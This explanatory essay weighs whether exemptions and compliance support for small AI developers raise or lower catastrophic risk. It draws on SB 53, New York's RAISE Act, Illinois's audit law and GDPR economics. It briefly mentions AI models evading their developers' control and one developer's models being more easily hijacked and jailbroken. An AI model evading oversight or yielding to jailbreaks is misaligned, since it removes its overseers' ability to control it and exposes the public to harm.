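# Whether lowering compliance costs for small AI developers increases or decreases catastrophic risk

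## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws require companies that build AI models to take steps such as testing them for dangerous abilities, publishing safety plans and reporting serious accidents. Compliance takes money and staff, and costs that are minor for a large company can be a serious burden for a small one. Legislators therefore often exempt small developers or help them comply. Some people think this relief makes a catastrophe more likely, because more companies can then build dangerous systems with less supervision. Others think it makes a catastrophe less likely, because it keeps a few companies from controlling the technology.

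California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, reflects both views. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetical operations, a level that only a few models had passed at the time, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*. Most of its duties, chiefly to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An earlier version of the bill set that threshold at $100 million. A company below the threshold that trains an equally powerful model has lighter duties.

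*California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that Collin McCune, head of government affairs at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), credited the law with some provisions that suit startups. But McCune objected to any regulation of how developers build AI, which he said "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players". Thomas Woodside, whose organization co-sponsored the bill, called such worries "overblown" in an interview for *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025). He said that training at the scale the law covers costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which a tiny startup cannot pay.

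The opposite complaint came from the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations. Their letter, reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), argued that the law "should focus on model risk, not developer size" because small companies can build risky models too, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. One of the associations has large AI developers as members, and they would have duties that smaller rivals escape. But the expert group that Newsom convened to advise on AI policy had used the same example in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) to caution against thresholds based on company size. The newsletter post *More on SB 53*, which opposes the whole law, adds that a model above the compute line "doesn't become safer because a lean startup trained it".

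The legislature partly conceded this when it found that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed (AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The state must now reconsider its definitions every year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited comments until June 1, 2026, and the first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027.

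### Basic definitions

*Compliance cost* is what a developer spends in money, staff time and delay to meet a legal duty and to show that it has met it. In a16z's interview *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at the firm, gives an example that involves all three. A startup of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with a background in law, must hire someone or pay an outside firm to write an impact report, and meanwhile its competitors move ahead. Work that a developer would do without the law is not a compliance cost. This matters for disclosure rules because, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* points out, companies already produce much of the required information for their own use. A duty to test a model and publish the results therefore costs little for a company that has already done the testing, while a company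 that has not must pay for the testing as well.

*Catastrophic risk* has a narrow legal sense and a broader one. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from lawful activity of the federal government and from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

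The broader sense is the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or worse, including loss of human control over AI and the use of AI to seize power. It requires greater harm than SB 53's definition, so a billion-dollar theft would not qualify, but it covers more ways the harm could happen. Under SB 53, a group that used AI to entrench itself over several years would cause no "single incident", and a government that did so lawfully would fall under the exclusion. The legal definition also covers only frontier models, so a model trained with less computing power cannot meet it, however dangerous the model is. Discussing the dispute over small developers requires the broader sense, because one side fears dangerous models below the legal threshold and the other fears the misuse of concentrated power.

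A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks. Capability is hard to measure in advance, so laws often use a *compute threshold*, a number of training operations above which a duty applies. SB 53, for example, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. The threshold stays fixed until someone changes it, while frontier models improve and developers learn to get more capability from each operation. It can therefore miss a dangerous model or cover one that is years behind the frontier.

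An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and can monitor how customers use the model, refuse some requests or withdraw it. Developers who release the weights lose this control over downloaded copies.

*Concentration* is the degree to which a few companies hold most of a market or capability. One can be concentrated without the other. If a thousand companies sell AI products but all rent their models from the same three laboratories, the product market is crowded but the underlying capability is highly concentrated.

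### Exemption and compliance support

Two kinds of policy lower compliance costs. An *exemption* removes or weakens a duty for developers below some size, as SB 53's revenue threshold does. *Compliance support* keeps the duty but makes it cheaper to meet, for example through free testing by a public body or ready-made templates. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests more modest forms of support, such as a well-designed reporting interface and fewer duplicate reports. SB 53 also includes some support. A developer may put its required disclosures in a document it publishes anyway, and the state may accept incident reporting under an equivalent federal rule in place of its own.

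Suppose, with invented figures, that a laboratory must test whether its model can help make biological weapons, and that complying costs $1 million, of which $700,000 goes to the tests and $300,000 to lawyers and documents. An exemption lets the laboratory avoid the whole cost, but the tests won't happen unless it would have run them anyway. A free public testing service saves the laboratory $700,000, and the tests still happen. Both policies make it cheaper to enter the business. Cheaper compliance may therefore raise catastrophic risk under one policy and lower it under the other, so an argument against exempting small developers is not necessarily an argument against helping them comply.

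The difference is smaller when a duty produces only paperwork. Exempting developers from such a duty does not reduce safety and might free staff for testing.

### Four kinds of small developer

"Small" can refer to revenue, staff or computing power, and a company may be small by one measure and large by another. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes that even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be relatively small by head count. Four kinds of company are often called small, and lowering compliance costs affects each differently.

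The *frontier startup* has wealthy investors, few employees and little revenue, and it trains models at or near the frontier. Appenzeller describes teams of a couple of PhD students who have raised more than $100 million, which he thinks is enough for a model of roughly the size some people would call frontier. How the law treats such a company depends on whether it measures revenue or spending on computing power. SB 53 gives the company the lighter duties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that New York's RAISE Act, in the version before the governor in autumn 2025, would have counted it as large once it spent $100 million on computing power. Such a company also may not stay small for long. One company with few employees, cited by a16z, reached an annual revenue rate of $500 million after about 15 months.

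The *open-weight follower* trains its own models some months behind the frontier and publishes the weights. DeepSeek is the usual example. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that its latest models in October 2025 fell below SB 53's compute threshold. But tests by a US government center indicated that these models were far more vulnerable than similar OpenAI and Anthropic models to hijacking and to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

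A *modifier* takes a model that someone else trained and trains it further, usually for a special purpose. This can cost very little. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) gives the example of a model that DeepSeek made by further training Llama, Meta's open-weight model. It estimates that the final training run cost under $1,000, while all the underlying research by Meta and DeepSeek cost close to $1 billion. DeepSeek was acting as a modifier here, so one company can be of more than one kind. Whether SB 53 covers modifiers is disputed. *More on SB 53* reads it as placing no duties on them, but a reader of the post objected because the law's count of training operations includes the original run as well as later fine-tuning.

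The *product builder* trains little or nothing. It might sell a program that summarizes contracts by sending them to a frontier laboratory's model over the internet. The laboratory controls the model and can cut off the product's access. Product builders and modifiers probably make up most of the companies people think of as AI startups. Of the four, they are the least likely to create a new dangerous capability, though a modifier can still make an existing model more dangerous.

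### The two arguments

The case against relief begins with the point that how much harm a model can cause depends on its capabilities, not on its developer's revenue. Newsom made a related point in 2024 when he vetoed SB 53's predecessor, which covered only the most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialized models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". If small developers can reach dangerous capabilities, then cheaper entry means more organizations that might release a harmful model, lose control of one or let thieves copy it, and for some kinds of harm a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. An exemption also removes the duties that would have made those developers careful. More competitors may push every developer to take less care over safety, and a regulator has more companies to watch.

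The case for relief begins with compliance costs, which weigh most on the smallest companies because a safety report takes much the same work whether a company has fifty employees or fifty thousand. *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, a commentary on a regulatory proposal from Anthropic, describes how this can protect established companies. They already pay for safety teams, lawyers and evaluators, so a law that requires these before deployment makes it harder for newcomers to compete. Appenzeller and Perault conclude that the market will become more concentrated and consumers will have fewer choices. This would harm competition, but a further premise is needed to connect it to catastrophic risk. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection offered two possible premises. The first is that when hospitals and banks all depend on a few models, one model can become a single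 point of failure, where a flaw disrupts many institutions at once. The second is that the people who control powerful systems may use them to suppress dissent. On this view, nobody could correct the failure or resist the misuse if no one else had comparable AI.

### From relief to risk

Both arguments rely on the same chain of causes. Relief changes what developers pay. What they pay changes who enters the field and how carefully they work. Entry and care then change the risk of catastrophe. To a first approximation,

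ΔR ≈ a·Δn − b·Δs

where ΔR is the change in catastrophic risk, Δn the number of developers that relief adds, and Δs the change in the care that existing developers take. The factor b is positive, since more care means less risk. The two sides disagree about the sign of a, the risk that a typical newcomer adds or takes away. Exemptions tend to raise n and lower s. If newcomers add risk, an exemption is therefore harmful on both counts, and if they reduce it, the benefit has to outweigh the lost care. Compliance support tends to raise both n and s. If newcomers reduce risk, support is good on both counts, and if they add risk, the extra care has to make up for it.

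Any link in the chain can fail. For example, relief may not change costs at all. A product builder with no duties under SB 53 gains nothing from an exemption, and an exempt frontier startup may keep paying for compliance because, as *More on SB 53* warns, the exemption could narrow or vanish as soon as the political will exists.

Lower compliance costs may also change neither how many developers enter the field nor how careful they are. If a training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars, the cost of a safety report is unlikely to decide whether anyone attempts it. Some developers also take precautions without being legally required to. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, when most such measures were voluntary.

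Finally, new entrants may not change the risk. The relevant measure is *marginal risk*, the risk an action adds to what would have existed without it. A developer that publishes a model no more capable than those already free to download may add very little. The hoped-for benefit, less concentrated control of the most capable models, may not appear either. If lower compliance costs bring in a thousand companies that all build products on models rented from the same three laboratories, control of the most capable models doesn't change.

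## What compliance costs, and whether it decides who enters

Both sides assume that cheaper compliance brings in more developers. One way to test this is to ask when a project is worth starting. A developer goes ahead if

E > K + F

where E is the income it expects from the project, K the cost of building the model or product, and F the cost of complying with the law. If relief lowers F by $1 million, it adds only those projects whose expected income fell short of their total cost by less than $1 million. In a business with thousands of small projects that barely pay, there may be many of these. There may be none in a business with a dozen competitors, each spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model whose income nobody can predict to the nearest $100 million.

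### Fixed costs, delay and legal uncertainty

Part of F is fixed, meaning it doesn't depend on the size of the company. Learning what the law requires and writing a safety plan are fixed costs. So is testing a model for dangerous abilities, which costs the same whether a thousand people will use the model or a hundred million. Other costs, such as those of monitoring customers and investigating incidents, are variable, meaning they grow with the business.

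As an invented example, suppose a law costs each company a fixed $1 million a year plus 0.5 percent of revenue, and each company's profit before compliance costs is 15 percent of revenue.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $5 million | $5 billion |
| Fixed compliance cost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Variable compliance cost | $25,000 | $25 million |
| Total, as a share of revenue | 20.5% | 0.52% |
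| Profit before compliance | $750,000 | $750 million |
| Profit after compliance | a loss of $275,000 | $724 million |

The large company pays about 25 times as much with little effect on its finances, while the small one makes a loss. Halving the fixed cost would return the small company to profit, whereas halving the variable cost would save it only $12,500.

The example makes two assumptions that often fail. It gives large and small companies the same fixed cost, but large companies usually have more models and products to account for, so theirs tends to be higher. It also measures that cost against revenue, which works poorly for companies funded by investors. A startup that has raised $100 million and sold nothing has no revenue, but $1 million is only 1 percent of its funds.

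Delay is a separate cost. If a startup spends $200,000 a month and a law holds up its product for three months, the wait costs $600,000 even if the paperwork is free. A large company may lose far more from the same wait, but it is less likely to run out of money. How long developers wait depends on the kind of law. SB 53 requires plans and reports but does not require developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a stricter system, based on US aircraft certification, in which a regulator must authorize a large training run before it starts and check the finished model before release. Under that system, a startup could lose more money waiting for a slow regulator than it spends on lawyers.

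The cost of legal uncertainty is harder to estimate. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect in May 2018, shows why such uncertainty can burden small companies. The maximum fine is 4 percent of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. A company with annual revenue of €5 billion therefore risks a fine of 4 percent of its revenue, while a company with €5 million risks a fine of four times its revenue. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) quotes a developer who withdrew several small apps because the legal situation was unclear. Lower fees or free templates would not have removed that worry, though clearer rules might have.

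### Estimates for AI rules

Most of the people who have estimated the cost of AI rules have a stake in the answer, and they have measured different things.

A 2021 study that Renda and colleagues prepared for the European Commission estimated that complying with the EU's AI Act would cost €29,277 a year for an AI product that costs €170,000 to develop, or about 17 percent of the development cost. Wu and Liu (2023) call this an underestimate in *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization*. They run PerceptIn, a startup that makes small self-driving vehicles, and report spending an average of $344,000 on compliance for each deployment, compared with $150,000 on research and development. In one European city, the company budgeted 20 working days and $10,000 to answer the authorities' questions, but needed 400 days and $200,000 because each answer led to further questions.

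PerceptIn's figures come from experience, unlike most estimates, but they are a poor guide to AI safety law. The company had to persuade governments to let driverless vehicles onto their streets, and its compliance costs include a two-year, $500,000 campaign in Japan that was partly marketing. Wu and Liu also argue for a new kind of business that would sell compliance services to startups. The reason for the overrun does apply to AI safety law, however. The city had no standard procedure, so nobody could say when the company had done enough.

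The Commission's figure applies only to products that the AI Act treats as high-risk, such as medical devices and some systems for managing workers. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites an estimate that these products make up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. Most companies that sell AI products in Europe would therefore not pay that cost.

General-purpose models come under other parts of the Act. The European Parliament proposed duties for these models that included internal and external testing and technical documentation. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), a memo for policymakers, compared the cost of these duties with the investment in chips, other hardware and engineers that a cutting-edge model requires, and concluded that the duties would not hinder innovation at the cutting edge. The comparison is fair for a company about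 to make that investment, but it doesn't show how heavy the burden would be for a company that spends a hundredth as much on a model with the same duties.

California commissioned cost estimates for its new privacy rules, which cover some uses of AI, from economists at a consulting firm and at California State University. The economists asked people in industry how long the work would take. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports the results. A company would need 120 hours in the first year to assess the privacy risks of its data processing, which would cost $6,768 at an average wage of $56.40 an hour. Letting consumers opt out of automated decisions would take a programmer 240 to 360 hours and cost $21,874 to $32,810. Later years would cost 15 to 30 percent as much.

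Rinehart writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally skeptical of regulation, and thinks these figures are too low. One persuasive reason is that the economists assumed a company's own staff would do the work, but a small company often has to hire a consultant. At a consultant's rate of $148 an hour, the 120 hours cost $17,760. A small company therefore pays more per hour and has less revenue to cover the cost. Rinehart also asked three chatbots to estimate the time, and two of them gave 400 to 580 hours. This is weak evidence, since their estimates were also guesses. But even 580 hours at the consultant's rate would cost only about $86,000.

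In 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule that is closer to frontier safety. It would have required companies with very large models or computing clusters to report to the government every quarter. The bureau expected the rule to affect at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each. At the wage that the California study used for lawyers, about $100 an hour, that is roughly $33,500 per company. Three business associations objected that the estimate was much too low, and the head of a company that handles cryptocurrency payments put the annual cost at $570,000 to $815,500. Both sides had a reason to skew the estimate, the bureau downward and the associations upward. Past errors don't show who was right, because federal estimates of this kind have missed in both directions. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200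 of them in 2018, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

The cost of frontier safety frameworks, in which developers describe how they will manage severe risks, is harder to estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) identifies two jurisdictions with rules on them, the EU and California. Writing a framework need not cost much more than the BIS reports, but following it can cost far more, because the developer may have to test its models repeatedly, protect the weights from theft and delay a release when a test goes badly. How much of this is a compliance cost depends on what the developer would have done anyway. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also recommends that outside auditors with access to a company's confidential information check its practices and safety claims. That would add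 the auditors' fees and the time employees spend giving them access to the company's systems.

### The bill beside the training run

Frontier training costs so much that these uncertainties may not affect who enters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that training cost $2.1 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and $41 million for GPT-4 in 2023. *Certified Safe* puts GPT-4 higher, at around $100 million, and says a single model will cost $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. Companies are spending even more on the data centers and chips used for training. Bengio and colleagues count hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data center investment.

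Suppose a framework, tests and an audit together cost $5 million a year, six times the highest estimate for the BIS rule. That is 5 percent of a $100 million training run and 0.5 percent of a $1 billion run. The share of a developer's total spending is lower, since it also pays for researchers, failed experiments and the computers that serve its customers. A company that can raise $1 billion can almost certainly raise $1.005 billion. Lower compliance costs would bring in a new frontier developer only if investors were so undecided about the project that a half-percent difference in cost changed their decision.

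The comparison covers only money. If a rule delayed a $1 billion model by six months, its developer could lose its lead over rivals, and a rule that left the developer's liability open might frighten investors more than any compliance expense. A frontier developer might also find it easier to raise money than to spare the few employees who understand the model well enough to test it, if they are also building the next one.

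### What happened after Europe's privacy law

The GDPR is the best-studied case of a costly rule that applied to digital companies of every size. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, recorded which outside technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15 percent, and the vendor market became more concentrated. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, tracked more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose, with most vendors losing market share. Websites with audiences outside the EU also cut back on vendors, although the law did not bind them. According to Janßen and colleagues, both teams found that the fall in vendor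 use was temporary.

In both studies, the websites chose which vendors to keep. A small vendor could lose business even if its own compliance costs were low, because its customers felt safer with a well-known one. Lowering a small company's compliance costs does not solve this problem.

Janßen and colleagues studied entry directly, using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The store offered 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017, but almost a million fewer within a year, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2 percent. They attribute both declines to the GDPR. In their explanation, which follows the condition for entry above, the law raised the cost of developing an app and also lowered the expected income by restricting the use of personal data for advertising. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because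 of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had developed an app and then decided not to launch it. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so the true shares may be higher.

*Response* (Kollnig and Binns 2022), published soon after the paper, offered another explanation for the disappearing apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet a newer technical standard, and it then removed large numbers of outdated ones. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps on one day in March, more than a month before the law took effect. Apple, which had always removed old apps, lost only about a tenth of its total in the quarters after the law took effect, and nearly as many before. Europe also accounted for less than 18 percent of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had caused the store to lose a third of its apps.

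This objection is strong against the figure for apps that left, but weaker against the figure for apps that never arrived, because Google's cleanup cannot explain a change in Apple's store. Janßen and colleagues show that developers added roughly 200,000 new apps a quarter to each store until mid-2017, and that the number had halved in both by late 2018. Kollnig and Binns looked at Apple's total, which can stay fairly steady while fewer new apps come in. But the GDPR applied to any app with users in the EU, so there is no unaffected group for comparison, and some of the decline may have been due to the app boom ending. The GDPR probably reduced entry, but the reduction could be well below half.

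The number of apps that later reached 10,000 installations fell at nearly the same rate as the number of apps overall. Developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed, so the law kept out future successes as well as failures. If success in AI is as hard to predict, higher costs could keep out a company that would later have challenged the leaders. By the same reasoning, nobody can assume that the companies kept out would have stayed harmless.

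The parallel is closest for companies with many small, cheap projects. An app developer can work alone for a few months and launch something. The GDPR also reduced developers' income, which a duty to test a model and publish the results does not do. Even an app developer might therefore have found such a duty easier to bear.

### Staying small to avoid a rule

If a duty begins at a certain company size, some companies may choose to stay below it. The standard example is France, where a company with 50 or more employees must set up a works council to represent employees and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012; results from the 2016 revision) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007. In tax records, far more firms had 49 employees than 50.

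Their model gives each firm a manager of ability α, who turns the work of n employees into output αf(n). The wage is w, and profit is

αf(n) − wn, if n ≤ 49

αf(n) − τwn − F, if n > 49

where F is a fixed cost of the rules and τ, which is greater than 1, works like a tax on each employee. A very able manager pays the extra cost and keeps growing. A slightly less able one earns more by stopping at 49. From the number of firms that stop, and from the shortage of larger firms, Garicano and colleagues estimate that the rules cost as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labor. They put the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely.

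Small firms gain in this model. The rules reduce larger firms' demand for workers, so wages fall, and small firms hire at the lower wage without paying to comply. When wages can adjust freely, small firms' profits rise by about 7 percent and more of them enter. An exemption can therefore give small firms an advantage they would not have if there were no rule, and hold back the most productive firms.

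However, the firms may not have stayed small. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) compared the number of employees firms declared for tax purposes with their payroll records, which are harder to manipulate, and found no spike at 49 in the payroll records. Around the threshold, the share of firms that declared too few employees jumped from about 50 to 70 percent. The share with a works council rose from around 25 to 60 percent when the declared number passed 49, so a firm could avoid the duty to have one by declaring fewer employees. A more detailed working paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), suggests that the threshold had only limited effects on growth. Garicano and colleagues say that their results hold when they allow for evasion, but it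 is hard to see how a spike found only in tax declarations can measure how many firms stopped hiring.

For AI, the two readings imply different dangers, since a developer might hold back its growth or might grow and misreport. Stopping just below SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue would seldom make sense. If crossing it costs $2 million a year and the company keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, it gains by stopping only if its revenue would otherwise have been less than $510 million. A fast-growing AI company could pass through that range in weeks.

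A compute threshold is easier to stay under. A developer that planned to use slightly more than 10^26 operations can use slightly fewer and lose almost nothing in capability. Like the French employers, it also does its own counting, which an outsider would have difficulty checking. So if AI companies bunch anywhere, it will probably be below a compute threshold, and some of the bunching may be due to underreporting.

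### When a lighter rule makes sense

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) finds that mid-sized firms spend a larger share of their wage bills on compliance than the smallest firms do. If compliance costs were mostly fixed, the smallest firms would be expected to spend the largest share. The paper rates 19,636 work tasks by how closely each relates to regulation, and combines the ratings with wage data from about 1.2 million American workplaces between 2002 and 2014. On its strictest definition, the average firm spent 1.34 percent of its wage bill on such tasks. Firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share, about 47 percent larger than that of the smallest firms and 18 percent larger than that of the largest.

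The share is most likely low among small firms because the law already exempts them from many duties. Trebbi and colleagues find evidence for this but none that inspectors leave small firms alone. Above 500 employees, firms hire compliance specialists and the share falls. The burden is therefore heaviest for firms too big for the exemptions and too small to spread the cost of specialists widely. An AI company that has just passed a revenue threshold could be in the same position.

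Despite this result, a uniform rule could still be expensive for small firms. Trebbi and colleagues measured only the staff and equipment of existing firms. They left out the one-time cost of learning the rules and the outside lawyers and consultants a seven-person company would rely on. The data also exclude firms that never opened because of regulation.

Economists have a general argument for regulating small firms more lightly. Brock and Evans (1985), in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, modeled a regulator that taxes firms for the harm they do to others, such as pollution. Collecting the tax is costly for both the firm and the regulator. They show that when this cost is a greater burden for small firms, a lighter rule for those firms can leave some people better off and nobody worse off. *Does Size Matter?*, an article on small business exemptions, reaches a similar conclusion for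 rules whose costs are fixed and whose benefits grow with the size of the firm. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, a survey for the Australian Treasury, support tiered rules but warn that they can discourage small firms from growing, which is the effect the French studies dispute.

The argument is easy to put in numbers. Let a rule prevent harm worth b for each dollar of a firm's revenue, and let it cost a fixed amount F plus v for each dollar. For a firm with revenue q, the rule does more good than it costs only if

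q > F / (b − v)

If F is $1 million, b is 3 cents and v is half a cent, the dividing line is $40 million in revenue, and applying the rule to a smaller firm wastes money. Halving F lowers the line to $20 million, so compliance support that reduces the fixed cost also reduces the number of firms that need an exemption.

This works for pollution because a small factory usually pollutes less than a large one. Catastrophic risk from AI is not tied to revenue in the same way. Suppose that testing a highly capable model lowers the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 100,000. The test is worth $10 million whether the developer earns $5 billion or nothing, so even a developer with no revenue should run it if it costs $1 million. If a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, the same test is wasted, even at the largest company. For catastrophic risk, the economic case for tiered rules therefore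 supports lighter duties for less capable models, and for smaller companies only to the extent that they build such models.

### The four kinds of developer

Compliance costs are most likely to determine who enters where building is cheap and many projects are barely profitable. They probably have little effect on whether a *frontier startup* enters, because its main obstacles are compute and talent. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists both among the barriers to entry. A startup with $100 million to spend can afford a $1 million compliance bill, and it already has the lighter duties under SB 53. Since such a company would enter anyway, an exemption would mainly affect how carefully it works. Only a requirement to get a regulator's approval before training or release would be likely to keep it out, more because of the delay than the fees.

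An *open-weight follower* is less certain to enter. It may spend far less on training than the leaders, and because it gives its weights away, it has less income to pay a fixed bill. If its model costs $10 million to train, the $5 million compliance bill assumed earlier would add 50% to the cost, and a group without a wealthy parent company might give up. But current thresholds exclude many of these models, including those DeepSeek had released by October 2025, and developers the rules don't cover gain nothing from relief. A follower near a threshold can also stay below it by planning a slightly smaller training run. And a developer based in China may care little about California's rules if it earns most of its money elsewhere.

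*Modifiers* would respond most strongly to compliance costs if a law covered them. In the DeepSeek example that Appenzeller and Perault give, the final training run cost less than $1,000, so even the $33,500 that the BIS rule implies would be more than 33 times the cost of the run. Few people would pay that for an experiment. This is mostly hypothetical so far, because it is disputed whether SB 53 applies to modifiers, but wider definitions are under discussion. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts as a frontier developer anyone who significantly extends the abilities of an existing frontier model, either by training it further or by adding features such as software tool use. If a law adopted that definition and offered no relief, many modifiers would stop or, like the French employers, carry on without telling anyone. Those who work anonymously on downloaded weights have the least to fear from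 ignoring the law, so a high compliance cost might mainly drive out modifiers who would have obeyed it.

The *product builder* most resembles the app developers of 2018. Its products are cheap to build, it has many competitors, and it cannot easily predict which products will succeed. Cheaper compliance could bring in many such companies. Frontier safety laws place few duties on a company that rents its model, so the savings would have to come from privacy and product rules such as California's or the EU's duties for high-risk systems. Automated compliance tools may also lower these costs without a change in the law.

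A product builder can have low compliance costs and still lose the sale. A hospital worried about its own liability may prefer a well-known supplier, as websites may have done after the GDPR. Exempting the small company does not reassure the hospital and may make it more cautious, since it then has to check the product itself. Free testing that ends in a certificate would save the small company money and give the hospital a reason to buy from it.

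## Where laws draw the line between small and large developers

A law that exempts some developers should keep duties on anyone who builds a model that could cause a catastrophe, and lift them from companies that cannot afford to comply. Few measures for drawing that line achieve both aims well. Training compute is a rough guide to what a model can do but a poor guide to whether its developer can pay a lawyer. Revenue has the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

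The three American states with frontier AI laws consider both the model and the developer's income, so a company with a dangerous model and little income gets most of the relief.

### The three state laws

Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists each group's obligations.

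Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model. The report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of this requires a safety test. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The law also protects safety employees who report serious dangers.

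A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and review it every year. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law sets no standard for how strict the framework must be. In its release reports, the company must summarize its risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It also normally sends the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

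The exemption thus removes the duties most likely to change how carefully a company works. A smaller frontier developer must still produce the release report, which adds almost no compliance cost because the company would give its customers most of the information anyway.

While writing the law, the legislature raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. It also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The committee's analysis presents these changes as responses to the bill's opponents. The higher threshold benefited companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, not struggling startups. If full compliance costs $5 million a year, as the previous section assumed, that is 5 percent of revenue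 for a company at the old threshold and 1 percent at the new one.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went through a similar change after Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The original version set a $100 million threshold for spending on compute and also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives the threshold for distilled models as $5 million in compute costs. Amendments in March 2026 replaced these provisions with California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). The amendments also cut each maximum penalty to a tenth or less of its original amount. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the new maximums as $1 million for a first violation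 and $3 million for later ones.

The amended act's definition of a frontier developer explicitly excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026. It uses the same two thresholds but requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as a significant step beyond the other states' laws. California and New York had both considered outside audits. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, California added an audit clause to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text, and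 New York dropped its version because of fierce opposition.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in an engrossed text that predates the signed law, gives a developer that newly qualifies as large 90 days before the audit duty begins. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the findings. Crossing the $500 million threshold raises compliance costs more in Illinois than elsewhere, because a company must pay for both a framework and an audit of it.

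| | Who has some duties | Who has the full duties | Outside audit | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Those with revenue above $500 million | Optional | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same | Same | Optional | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Same | Same | Every year | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
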